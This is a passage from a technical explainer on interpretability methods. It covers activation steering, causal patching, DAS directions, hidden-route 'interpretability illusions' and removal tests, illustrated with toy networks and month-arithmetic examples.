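In Qwen, the natural-size result is about what we would expect if the effect were proportional to the vector's length, since 0.544 divided by 77 is about 0.007. The small vector therefore seems to do the same thing as the large one, but far more weakly.

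In Llama, the task's own vector had a clear positive effect, and control vectors of equal size did not. In Qwen, one of these controls, a vector for another task, worked at least as well as the task's own, so the success of the past-tense vector is weak evidence of what it represents.

The failed patch at one layer is limited evidence because it changes only the final token, so later layers can still read the mismatched examples at the earlier tokens. The attention heads that supplied the vectors also seem to be in later layers (16 to 18 in Qwen and 13 in Llama, if the researchers list layer before head, as is usual). At layers 7 and 8, the final token may not hold much information about the task yet. Shih and colleagues say the model could represent the task at another position or layer, or spread it over several activations.

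One experiment tested whether the model turns the vector into a lasting representation of the task by adding the vector at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. The subtraction left in place any changes that the layers in between had made. In all 14 cases tested, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the vector was subtracted late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. This is evidence against the model converting the vector early on into a task state that no longer needs it.

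Shih and colleagues also compared a function vector with the hidden-bit edit on the quaternion puzzle. The vector produced the intended next bit in 64 percent of new trials, and the edit did so in 80 percent. They describe these success rates as similar, but guessing would give 50 percent, so the vector was clearly weaker. The average cosine similarity between the two changes was only about 0.25, and no more than 13 percent of the vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace.

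These results have a narrow scope. The researchers picked one task and one layer for each language model because steering worked well there, so the difference between Qwen and Llama may come from the task or the layer. The positive result comes from models fine-tuned on a small artificial puzzle, so it shows what a changed internal value looks like but not how often ordinary steering produces one.

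The tenfold stretch that Feucht and colleagues use on month questions raises the same concern about size. But when they patched the sum between tasks, the patches worked at their natural size and at a single layer, while the function-vector patches did not.

### Changing what the answers are called

A steering vector can also push the model toward a particular label, regardless of the answer it stands for. To detect this, the researcher keeps the vector fixed and reassigns the labels to different answers.

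*What Does Activation Steering Control?* applies this test to questions about whether a behavior is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. The vectors came from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, so a vector toward "expected" should favor C. If A is then redefined to mean "expected", a vector that steers toward the meaning should favor A, while one that steers toward the letter should still favor C.

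The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the intended answer relative to the original one, pooled over four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors:

| Meaning of A, B, C | Measured by the original letters | Measured by the meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
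| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original labels, the vectors seem to control the model's judgment very well. After relabeling, they mostly push the model toward the old letters. The meaning-based effect is largest in the row where taboo keeps its old letter, so some of that effect may also come from the letters.

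To find the part of each vector that produces this effect, the researchers then calculated which directions in the activations most directly change the scores of the letters. The component along these directions made up 15.4 percent of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3 percent of the letter effect. The rest of the vector produced 1 percent. Removing the letter component did not make the vector follow the meaning any better, so the component was not masking a strong effect of meaning.

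When the researchers built a vector from activations at the end of the situation's description, before the answer options appeared, the letter effect shrank by 98 percent. The effect also depended on depth. Halfway through the models, the vectors slightly favored meaning over letters, but three-quarters of the way through, they clearly favored letters. Feucht and colleagues edit the sum at layer 18 of Llama's 32 layers, a little past halfway. That is somewhat reassuring, but the transition point varied between models and may also vary between tasks.

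Steering sometimes shifts a model toward an answer's meaning rather than its label. In a larger test that also varied the order of the answers and their symbols, the effect of steering tracked meaning more than letters in Qwen, while the other three models showed the opposite. On another set of moral judgments, the pooled effect tracked meaning more closely under all five new labelings. A researcher therefore has to run the test on the model and task in question.

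Shih and colleagues used a version with two arbitrary labels, 0 and 1. Let g₀ be the change in the score of label 0 relative to label 1 when 0 is the correct answer, and g₁ the same change when 1 is correct. They separated the effect into

S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

An edit that raises the correct answer's relative score by 2 gives g₀ = 2 and g₁ = −2, so S = 2 and T = 0. An edit that always raises label 0 by 2 gives g₀ = g₁ = 2, so S = 0 and T = 2. For function vectors, S was −0.32 and T was −1.09 in Qwen, and S was −0.25 and T was 0.23 in Llama. The part of the effect that followed the meaning slightly favored the wrong answer, which rules out a general signal for "correct answer".

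A push can also favor different labels on different questions. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a vector built to favor correct answers in Gemma-3-4B instead favored whichever answer was already more likely, so it helped only when the correct answer was ahead and hurt when a wrong one was. If most of the questions in an evaluation are easy, this effect could look like better judgment.

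### Testing rules the model already handles

Another way to detect a pushed answer is to apply the edit where the model doesn't need it. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, call this Cross-Rule Transfer. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model nearly always answered "entailment", meaning that the statement follows. It correctly accepted that "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", but it also accepted that "Alice is married to Alice" follows from "Alice is married to Bob". It didn't recognize any of the 4,957 contradictions in one test.

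Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the average activation of failed contradiction examples from that of successful ones and added the resulting vector in layer 13 of 16. When they used it only on the kinds of rules the model got wrong, accuracy rose to 100 percent. The vector could have done this without repairing the model's reasoning. Every success had ended in the word "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment", so the vector could have encoded only the difference between the two words.

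Their test has four steps:

1. Find rules that the model already handles with at least 95 percent accuracy.
2. Apply the vector to all questions about those rules.
3. Measure the drop in accuracy and count how many errors use the label that the vector was meant to produce.
4. Treat the vector as a label push if accuracy falls sharply and that label dominates the errors.

On 500 questions about rules the model had mastered, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 percent. In all 298 errors, the model wrongly answered "contradiction". Because the errors were all the same, a push toward that word is a more likely explanation than damage to the model, which could also lower accuracy.

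The researchers got more direct evidence that the vector was pushing the answer by varying when they applied it. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. Adding the vector only at the label raised accuracy on the failing rules to 100 percent, while adding it only during the reasoning had no effect. The researchers got the same accuracy by adding a constant to the label's score, without changing the activations.

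A high score after the second step is weaker evidence of a general repair to the model's reasoning than Yuan and Vlachos suggest, because a vector that does nothing would also leave accuracy unchanged. The vector has to fix the failing rules and preserve the others under the same settings. Even then, it could work through some feature that happens to separate the two sets of rules.

The evidence comes mainly from one small model, Llama. Yuan and Vlachos also tried the test on a Qwen model, but it answered only 45 percent of the supposedly easy questions correctly, too few to meet their requirement. With Llama, accuracy fell similarly on ordinary English sentences, from at least 95 percent to 35 percent.

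### Swapping the operation on month questions

For the months, the operation to swap is the one the model performs after computing the sum. Feucht and colleagues already vary it to some extent by steering several tasks with the same value, but a direction associated with both "6" and "June" could explain some of those results. A stricter test would use a second step that gives an answer other than June.

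Suppose the model reads "four months after March", whose sum is 7, and the researcher writes 11. The questions below, which are invented, differ in what the model has to do with the resulting month:

| The question asks for | No edit | Model uses the written sum | Edit only pushes "November" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The month itself | July | November | November |
| The month right after it | August | December | November |
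| The month right before it | June | October | November |
| Its number of days | 31 | 30 | November or 31 |

The usual change from 7 to 6 would be a poor choice here. The month before July is June, so an edit that did nothing would give the same answer as one that pushed "June".

If the model answers December, October and 30 on the last three questions, it has used the new value in a further step, which would be strong evidence against a push toward one word. If it answers August, June and 31, the edit either missed the value or came too late for the second step to use it. If it keeps answering November, a push is the obvious explanation, though others are possible.

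Alternatively, the model may combine the two steps into one addition. For the month right after "four months after March", it could compute 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 in layer 18. Writing 11 would then replace the total, so a successful edit would produce November. The researcher can check this by applying the addition probes before editing. If they output 8, the model has already included the extra step. The question about the number of days avoids this problem because no addition converts a month into its length. But it has few possible answers, so answers often match by chance and the test needs more trials.

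The layer matters for the same reason. In a multi-step task, *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) found that vectors for an intermediate quantity worked best around layers 14 to 17, and vectors for the final answer from layer 18 on. An edit made after the model has finished the second step can change only the answer. The researcher should therefore use patching to locate the intermediate sum separately for each kind of question.

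If the model can't do both steps at once, the researcher can write out the first result, as Shih and colleagues did. The prompt could read "Four months after March is July. Two months after that is". An early edit at "July" would change the model's internal month to November but leave the written word alone. The answer should then be January instead of September, and changing "two" to "three" should give February instead of October. Engels and colleagues' edits to the starting month come close to this test, because the same written month has to give different answers for different offsets. They support the idea that the model uses the starting month, but they don't test whether it uses the sum.

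Relabeling works for months too. The researcher can list the twelve months in random order, number them, and ask for the number of the correct one. If June is number 9 on the list, an edit that writes a sum of 6 should produce the answer 9. An answer of 6 would suggest that the edit pushes the written number straight into the output. Reshuffling the list for each question would keep a fixed preference for one number from looking like success.

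A researcher can adapt Cross-Rule Transfer by applying the same edit to questions that mention a calculation but don't depend on its result. For example, the answer to "Which month does the phrase 'four months after March' mention?" is March. If writing 11 makes the model answer November, the edit is pushing a month into the output or disrupting how the model reads the question. If the model still answers March, that is evidence that the edit changed the internal value only if the same edit, at the same α, also changes answers that do depend on the sum.

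## When steering works by a route the model does not normally use

Suppose an edit changes a sum from 7 to 6, and the model answers June instead of July and uses the 6 correctly in any further steps. The model can compute with the edited value, but that value may have reached the answer through neurons that are inactive on every ordinary month question. The steering would then show what a researcher can make the model do, but not how the model arrives at July without the edit.

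### A network with a hidden route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network of three hidden neurons. For an input x, the neurons hold h = (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The input reaches the output only through h₃. The first neuron also holds x, but its output weight is zero, so it is *disconnected*. The second neuron has the largest output weight but is 0 for every input, so it is *dormant*.

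Now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along one direction at a time:

| Direction patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch produces the right output by a route the network does not normally use. The two runs differ in h₁, and the direction combines h₁ with h₂, so the patch writes half of that difference into h₂. This sets h₂ to 2, a value that no input produces, and adds 4 to the output. The neuron that the network normally uses, h₃, stays at 1.

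Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model unfinished sentences, such as one in which Mary and John visit a store and John hands a bottle of milk to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction in the layer-8 MLP's hidden activations that seemed to encode which name came first, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

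To check for a hidden route, they split the direction into a part that the MLP's output weights map to zero and a part that affects the MLP's output. If patching along the second part alone has little effect, the direction depends on the first. They also compared how much ordinary activations vary along each part, since a dormant part should hardly vary. Finally, they patched the whole MLP.

This table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means the average preference disappeared. The second column repeats the test for a direction in the residual stream after layer 8. In that column, "read" refers to the part that three attention heads use to choose which name to copy.

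| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect in the second row, and the MLP as a whole had the opposite effect. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, where a signal from earlier layers at the same token can't bypass the edit. Feucht and colleagues' rotations act on the residual stream, which makes this kind of hidden route less likely.

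### Whether to call it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call such a direction an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check also rejects genuine directions. In the three-neuron network, the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so only the part (0, 0.4, 0.2) of the h₃ direction affects the output. Patching with this part alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The check therefore removes 80 percent of the effect of h₃, the only neuron the network really uses.

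This result depends on leaving the part at its length of about 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, as a patch along a direction normally requires, the output rises to the full 5. But the same happens for the hidden-route direction, because its readable part points the same way. The check can't distinguish the two directions with either method because this network has a single output. GPT-2's MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so the check is more informative there.

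Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, and that there is no reason to expect a genuine representation to exclude those directions. If a hidden route exists, they would regard it as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their small network are partly arbitrary, since rotating the axes of the hidden layer can make the hidden-route direction look like the normal one. But they reply that in a transformer such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which would make a worse explanation.

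The two teams also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. They note that lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a 50 percent effect without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components usually share a signal, so a component matters if patching it consistently removes half of the preference for the right name. They also found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions don't reflect something the MLP learned.

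Much of the dispute depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Steering through a hidden route is good evidence that an edit can control the model, but poor evidence about how the model answers ordinary questions.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

In GPT-2's MLP, one direction had a larger effect than the whole layer that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. They compare every learned direction with *whole-state patching*, which copies the entire activation at the same place from the other run. Because patching involves no training, it shows what the network itself transmits there.

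Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives the output's response to a small change in each coordinate. To first order, which means treating the output as a linear function of the activation, whole-state patching changes the output by w · Δ. Patching along a direction d of length 1 changes it by (w · d)(d · Δ). If the directions d₁, d₂, … are at right angles and span the whole space, then

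Σ (w · dᵢ)(dᵢ · Δ) = w · Δ

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts combined shift the output in the opposite direction.

In the three-neuron network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds 4 to the output, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 subtracts 4, and patching h₃ adds 4. Patching the whole state adds 4 in total because the effects of the first two directions cancel. They don't cancel when only one of those directions is patched.

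Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example in which a part does exceed the whole. The activation changes by Δ = (1, 0) and the gradient is w = (1, 1). The direction halfway between them has the largest effect:

| What is patched | Change in the activation | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The halfway direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The direction at right angles to it | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

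The halfway direction has its extra effect because it moves the activation along the second coordinate, which has the same value in both runs. The perpendicular direction reverses this movement. If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, whole-state patching has no effect, but the new halfway direction still changes the output by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues describe this hidden route.

How far a trained direction exceeds the whole depends mostly on its objective. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for DAS, keeps rewarding the direction for making the target answer more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS with several objectives on 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first used the last activation before the output, where whole-state patching has exactly the same effect, T, as replacing the whole input:

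| Training objective | Effect of the DAS direction |
|---|---|
| Make the target answer more probable | 1.64–3.00 T (medians for the 14 models) |
| Match all next-token probabilities of the other run | 0.91–1.06 T (medians for the 14 models) |
| Minimize the squared distance from T | typically within 3% of T |

They then tested earlier layers in the six smallest models. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. Aiming for T no longer helped much, since one place usually transmits only part of T. When they aimed for the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, the excess nearly disappeared, which is strong evidence that the excess comes from the objective.

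At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small (median 0.04 T), but a tenth were above 0.43 T. Many acted through attention, because editing along a learned direction can make later tokens attend more to the edited token than they do in either ordinary run.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that anyone who reports a learned effect should:

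1. measure whole-state patching at the same place, both alone and together with one other region of the sentence, and take the larger effect
2. divide the learned effect by this reference, and attribute any excess to the training objective
3. if the reference is not above zero, not treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses that place.

They also suggest repeating the edit with all later attention weights frozen at their values from the unedited run. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judges the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", with effects given as multiples of T:

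| Place | DAS | Whole state | Ratio | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | none | 0.006 |

In whole-state patching, "cherished" contributes about a tenth of T at layer 10, although DAS alone would suggest that it carries most of the sentiment there.

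The check only measures the size of an effect. In the three-neuron network, the hidden-route direction has a ratio of exactly 1 and would pass.

### Applying the check to a rotation

Feucht and colleagues fitted their probes to read sums, so the fitting did not reward a large effect on the answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz's results for untrained directions are fairly reassuring. In the six small models, the difference between class means had 0.88 times the total effect of whole-state patching, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. But the direction halfway between these two, also untrained, had 2.11 times the effect, and a probe could also point somewhere in between. Choosing the layer, the periods or α by hit rate also favors larger effects.

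The scaling factor α is a bigger concern. The rule that parts add up to the whole applies to patches that copy part of a natural difference, and such a part is never longer than the difference itself. A rotation with α = 1 roughly fits this description, but a rotation with α = 10 doesn't. For a change from 7 to 6 on circles of radius 1, the distances are:

| Period | Distance with α = 1 | Distance with α = 10 | Ratio |
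|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 9.2 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 9.1 | 29 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 9.0 | 72 |

The edit therefore exceeds the natural change most on the period-50 circle, where 6 and 7 are almost the same point.

As a reference, a researcher can copy the last token's whole activation after layer 18 from "two months after April", whose sum is 6, into "four months after March". They can then compare how much this patch and the rotation each raise the log odds of June over July. A hit rate would hide a larger effect from the rotation, since both edits could reach 100 percent. Feucht and colleagues' whole-activation patches show that the model uses the last token's activation at around this layer, but nobody has reported how much the rotation's effect exceeds that of such a patch at each α. Shih and colleagues' function vectors would probably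 fail this comparison, since they worked only when they were far longer than the natural change.

### Edits that push activations off-distribution

Even an unscaled patch can create an activation that the model never produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, which includes the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They call such a departure harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behavior in some other context.

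In another example, a small network classifies activations as A or B. Its next layer has three neurons, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero:

- ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if the three outputs add up to more than zero. Adding the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), should turn B into A:

| Activation | The three neurons | Answer |
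|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B, steered | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B, steered | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

The hit rate is 100 percent, but the first success depends on the third neuron, which is inactive on every natural input. The second success uses a neuron that is also active on natural A inputs. The same steering vector can therefore work through a normally unused route on one input and a normal route on another.

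Distance from natural activations is a poor guide to whether steering worked by a route the model does not normally use, so norm and cosine checks can miss these cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and the researchers could switch them off after an edit to see whether its success depended on them. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", successes through the hidden pathways were usually *closer* to natural activations than genuine successes were. Using distance to the nearest natural activation to identify the hidden-pathway successes gave a score of only 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. This may be because a hidden pathway lets a small edit change the model's choice.

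Liu and Chen got better results by looking at later layers. They recorded each MLP neuron's normal range on prompts with the same answer, repeated the edit with every neuron held within its range, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. In the three-neuron network, holding h₂ at 0 returns the output from 5 to 1, which exposes the hidden route. In the language models, this test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons left their normal range, but it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual.

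They also found that scaling up an edit can be enough to activate a hidden pathway. Some of their DAS directions came from the original models, so training could not have aimed them at the added pathways. When they applied these directions at up to four times normal strength, 31 to 77 percent of the successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on pathways that pushed neurons out of their natural range. This result doesn't show how common such pathways are, because the researchers designed them to switch on just beyond that range.

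Hidden pathways seem rare in unmodified models, which is the best reply to Grant and colleagues' worry. Liu and Chen found that in these models, at most 0.8 percent of successes with standard edits depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30 percent of successes on subject-verb agreement showed such dependence when they prevented DAS from using the main directions in the model's activations. But the test detected at most 2.6 percent of the successes that used added pathways keeping every neuron in range, so it would miss most pathways of this kind. Liu and Chen also tested edits only up to five times the natural difference.

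A researcher could run the same test on the month rotation, using neuron ranges from questions whose correct answer is June. If the model still answered June at α = 10 with its neurons held within those ranges, the tenfold stretch would be less worrying.

### Different directions with the same effect

A successful edit also doesn't show that its direction is the only one that would work. In the three-neuron network, h₃ and (1, 1, 0)/√2 are perpendicular, yet patching along either gives the same output for every pair of inputs.

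Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument. Let J be the matrix that gives the response of each output score to small changes in the activation. Adding a steering vector v changes the scores by about Jv. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and no test of the model's outputs can show which of them represents the concept.

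They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using difference-of-means vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness. Adding a random perpendicular vector changed the trait scores by an average of only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. They also compared each vector with the direction in which the same activations varied most. The two directions had cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

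These experiments are weaker than they look. The vector v plus a random addition still contains all of v, so the first result mainly shows that most random additions do little. The second compares two steered models with each other, so the two vectors would also appear equivalent if neither had much effect. That would be the simplest explanation for two vectors that point in nearly opposite directions. The proof covers only small edits and requires v₀ to have no effect on any prompt, including those not tested.

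Probes provide evidence beyond what output tests can, because a probe's directions must also carry the variable on ordinary inputs. This requirement rules out many alternatives, but not the quiet directions that caused errors in Emneby and colleagues' least-squares probes.

The problem gets worse when researchers have more freedom in how they match a network to an algorithm. According to Grant and colleagues, Sutter and co-workers argued in 2025 that a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm. Researchers could then learn nothing about the network from perfect patching accuracy, since the map itself could have learned the task.

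The best reply is to restrict the map. The Fourier probes are linear, their target angles are fixed in advance, and Feucht and colleagues fitted them on addition rather than months, so the probes have little room to learn the month task themselves. Linearity is only a partial safeguard, however. Tanyel and Ayvaz showed that even a single direction can exceed the whole state, and they note that Sutter and co-workers saw linear maps score higher than the network's own accuracy.

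### Removing the direction

Steering shows that a direction is *sufficient* to change the answer, but not that it is *necessary*, meaning that the model depends on it to produce its usual answer. To test necessity, a researcher removes the activation's component along the direction and checks whether the behavior disappears.

A 2026 experiment on Llama-3 found that a direction can pass the first test and fail the second. The behavior was sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The experimenter calculated one direction from the difference between class means and another from the weights of a logistic-regression probe:

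| Test | Class means | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|
| Detects sycophancy | Yes | Yes |
| Subtracting the direction reduces sycophancy | Yes | Yes |
| Removing the component reduces sycophancy | Yes | No |

Both directions detected sycophancy in new examples with a score of at least 0.91, and subtracting more of either direction reduced sycophancy further. They would have seemed equally good without the third test.

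A likely explanation is that the probe's direction only partly overlaps with the one the model uses. If their cosine similarity is c, removing the probe's direction leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the component along the model's direction. With c = 0.3, 91 percent remains. Increasing the steering strength can compensate for a poor match, but removal has no adjustable strength, so it is a useful complement to an edit that needs α = 10.

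A change in output after removing a direction doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction. In the three-neuron network with input 1, removing the component along the hidden-route direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0. Removing a component has the same effect as patching it from an input where it is zero, so removal can activate the same hidden route. Holding h₂ at its normal value of 0 keeps the output at 1, which again shows that the effect depends on that route.

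Backup pathways cause the opposite error. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing one component activated others that are normally inactive. For example, GPT-2 Small has backup attention heads that behave somewhat like the heads that normally copy the name in the Mary and John task.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main pathway normally adds 3 to the log odds of the right answer and the backup adds nothing. If removing the direction disables the main pathway and the backup then adds 2, the log odds fall by only 1. The model still gives the right answer, so the direction looks unnecessary, even though the whole contribution of 3 normally depends on it. To avoid this mistake, a researcher can hold the suspected backup components at their values from the unedited run, so that the log odds fall by the full 3. Holding every later component fixed would not work on month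 questions, because the later layers have to convert the sum into a month.

Feucht and colleagues switched off the 28 addition neurons, which comes close to testing whether the model needs the month circles. The model still answered some month questions correctly, which may be because a backup switched on or because other parts of the model help on every question. Removing the activations' components in the probe planes directly would help separate these explanations, if done once with the later layers free to respond and once with suspected backups held fixed.
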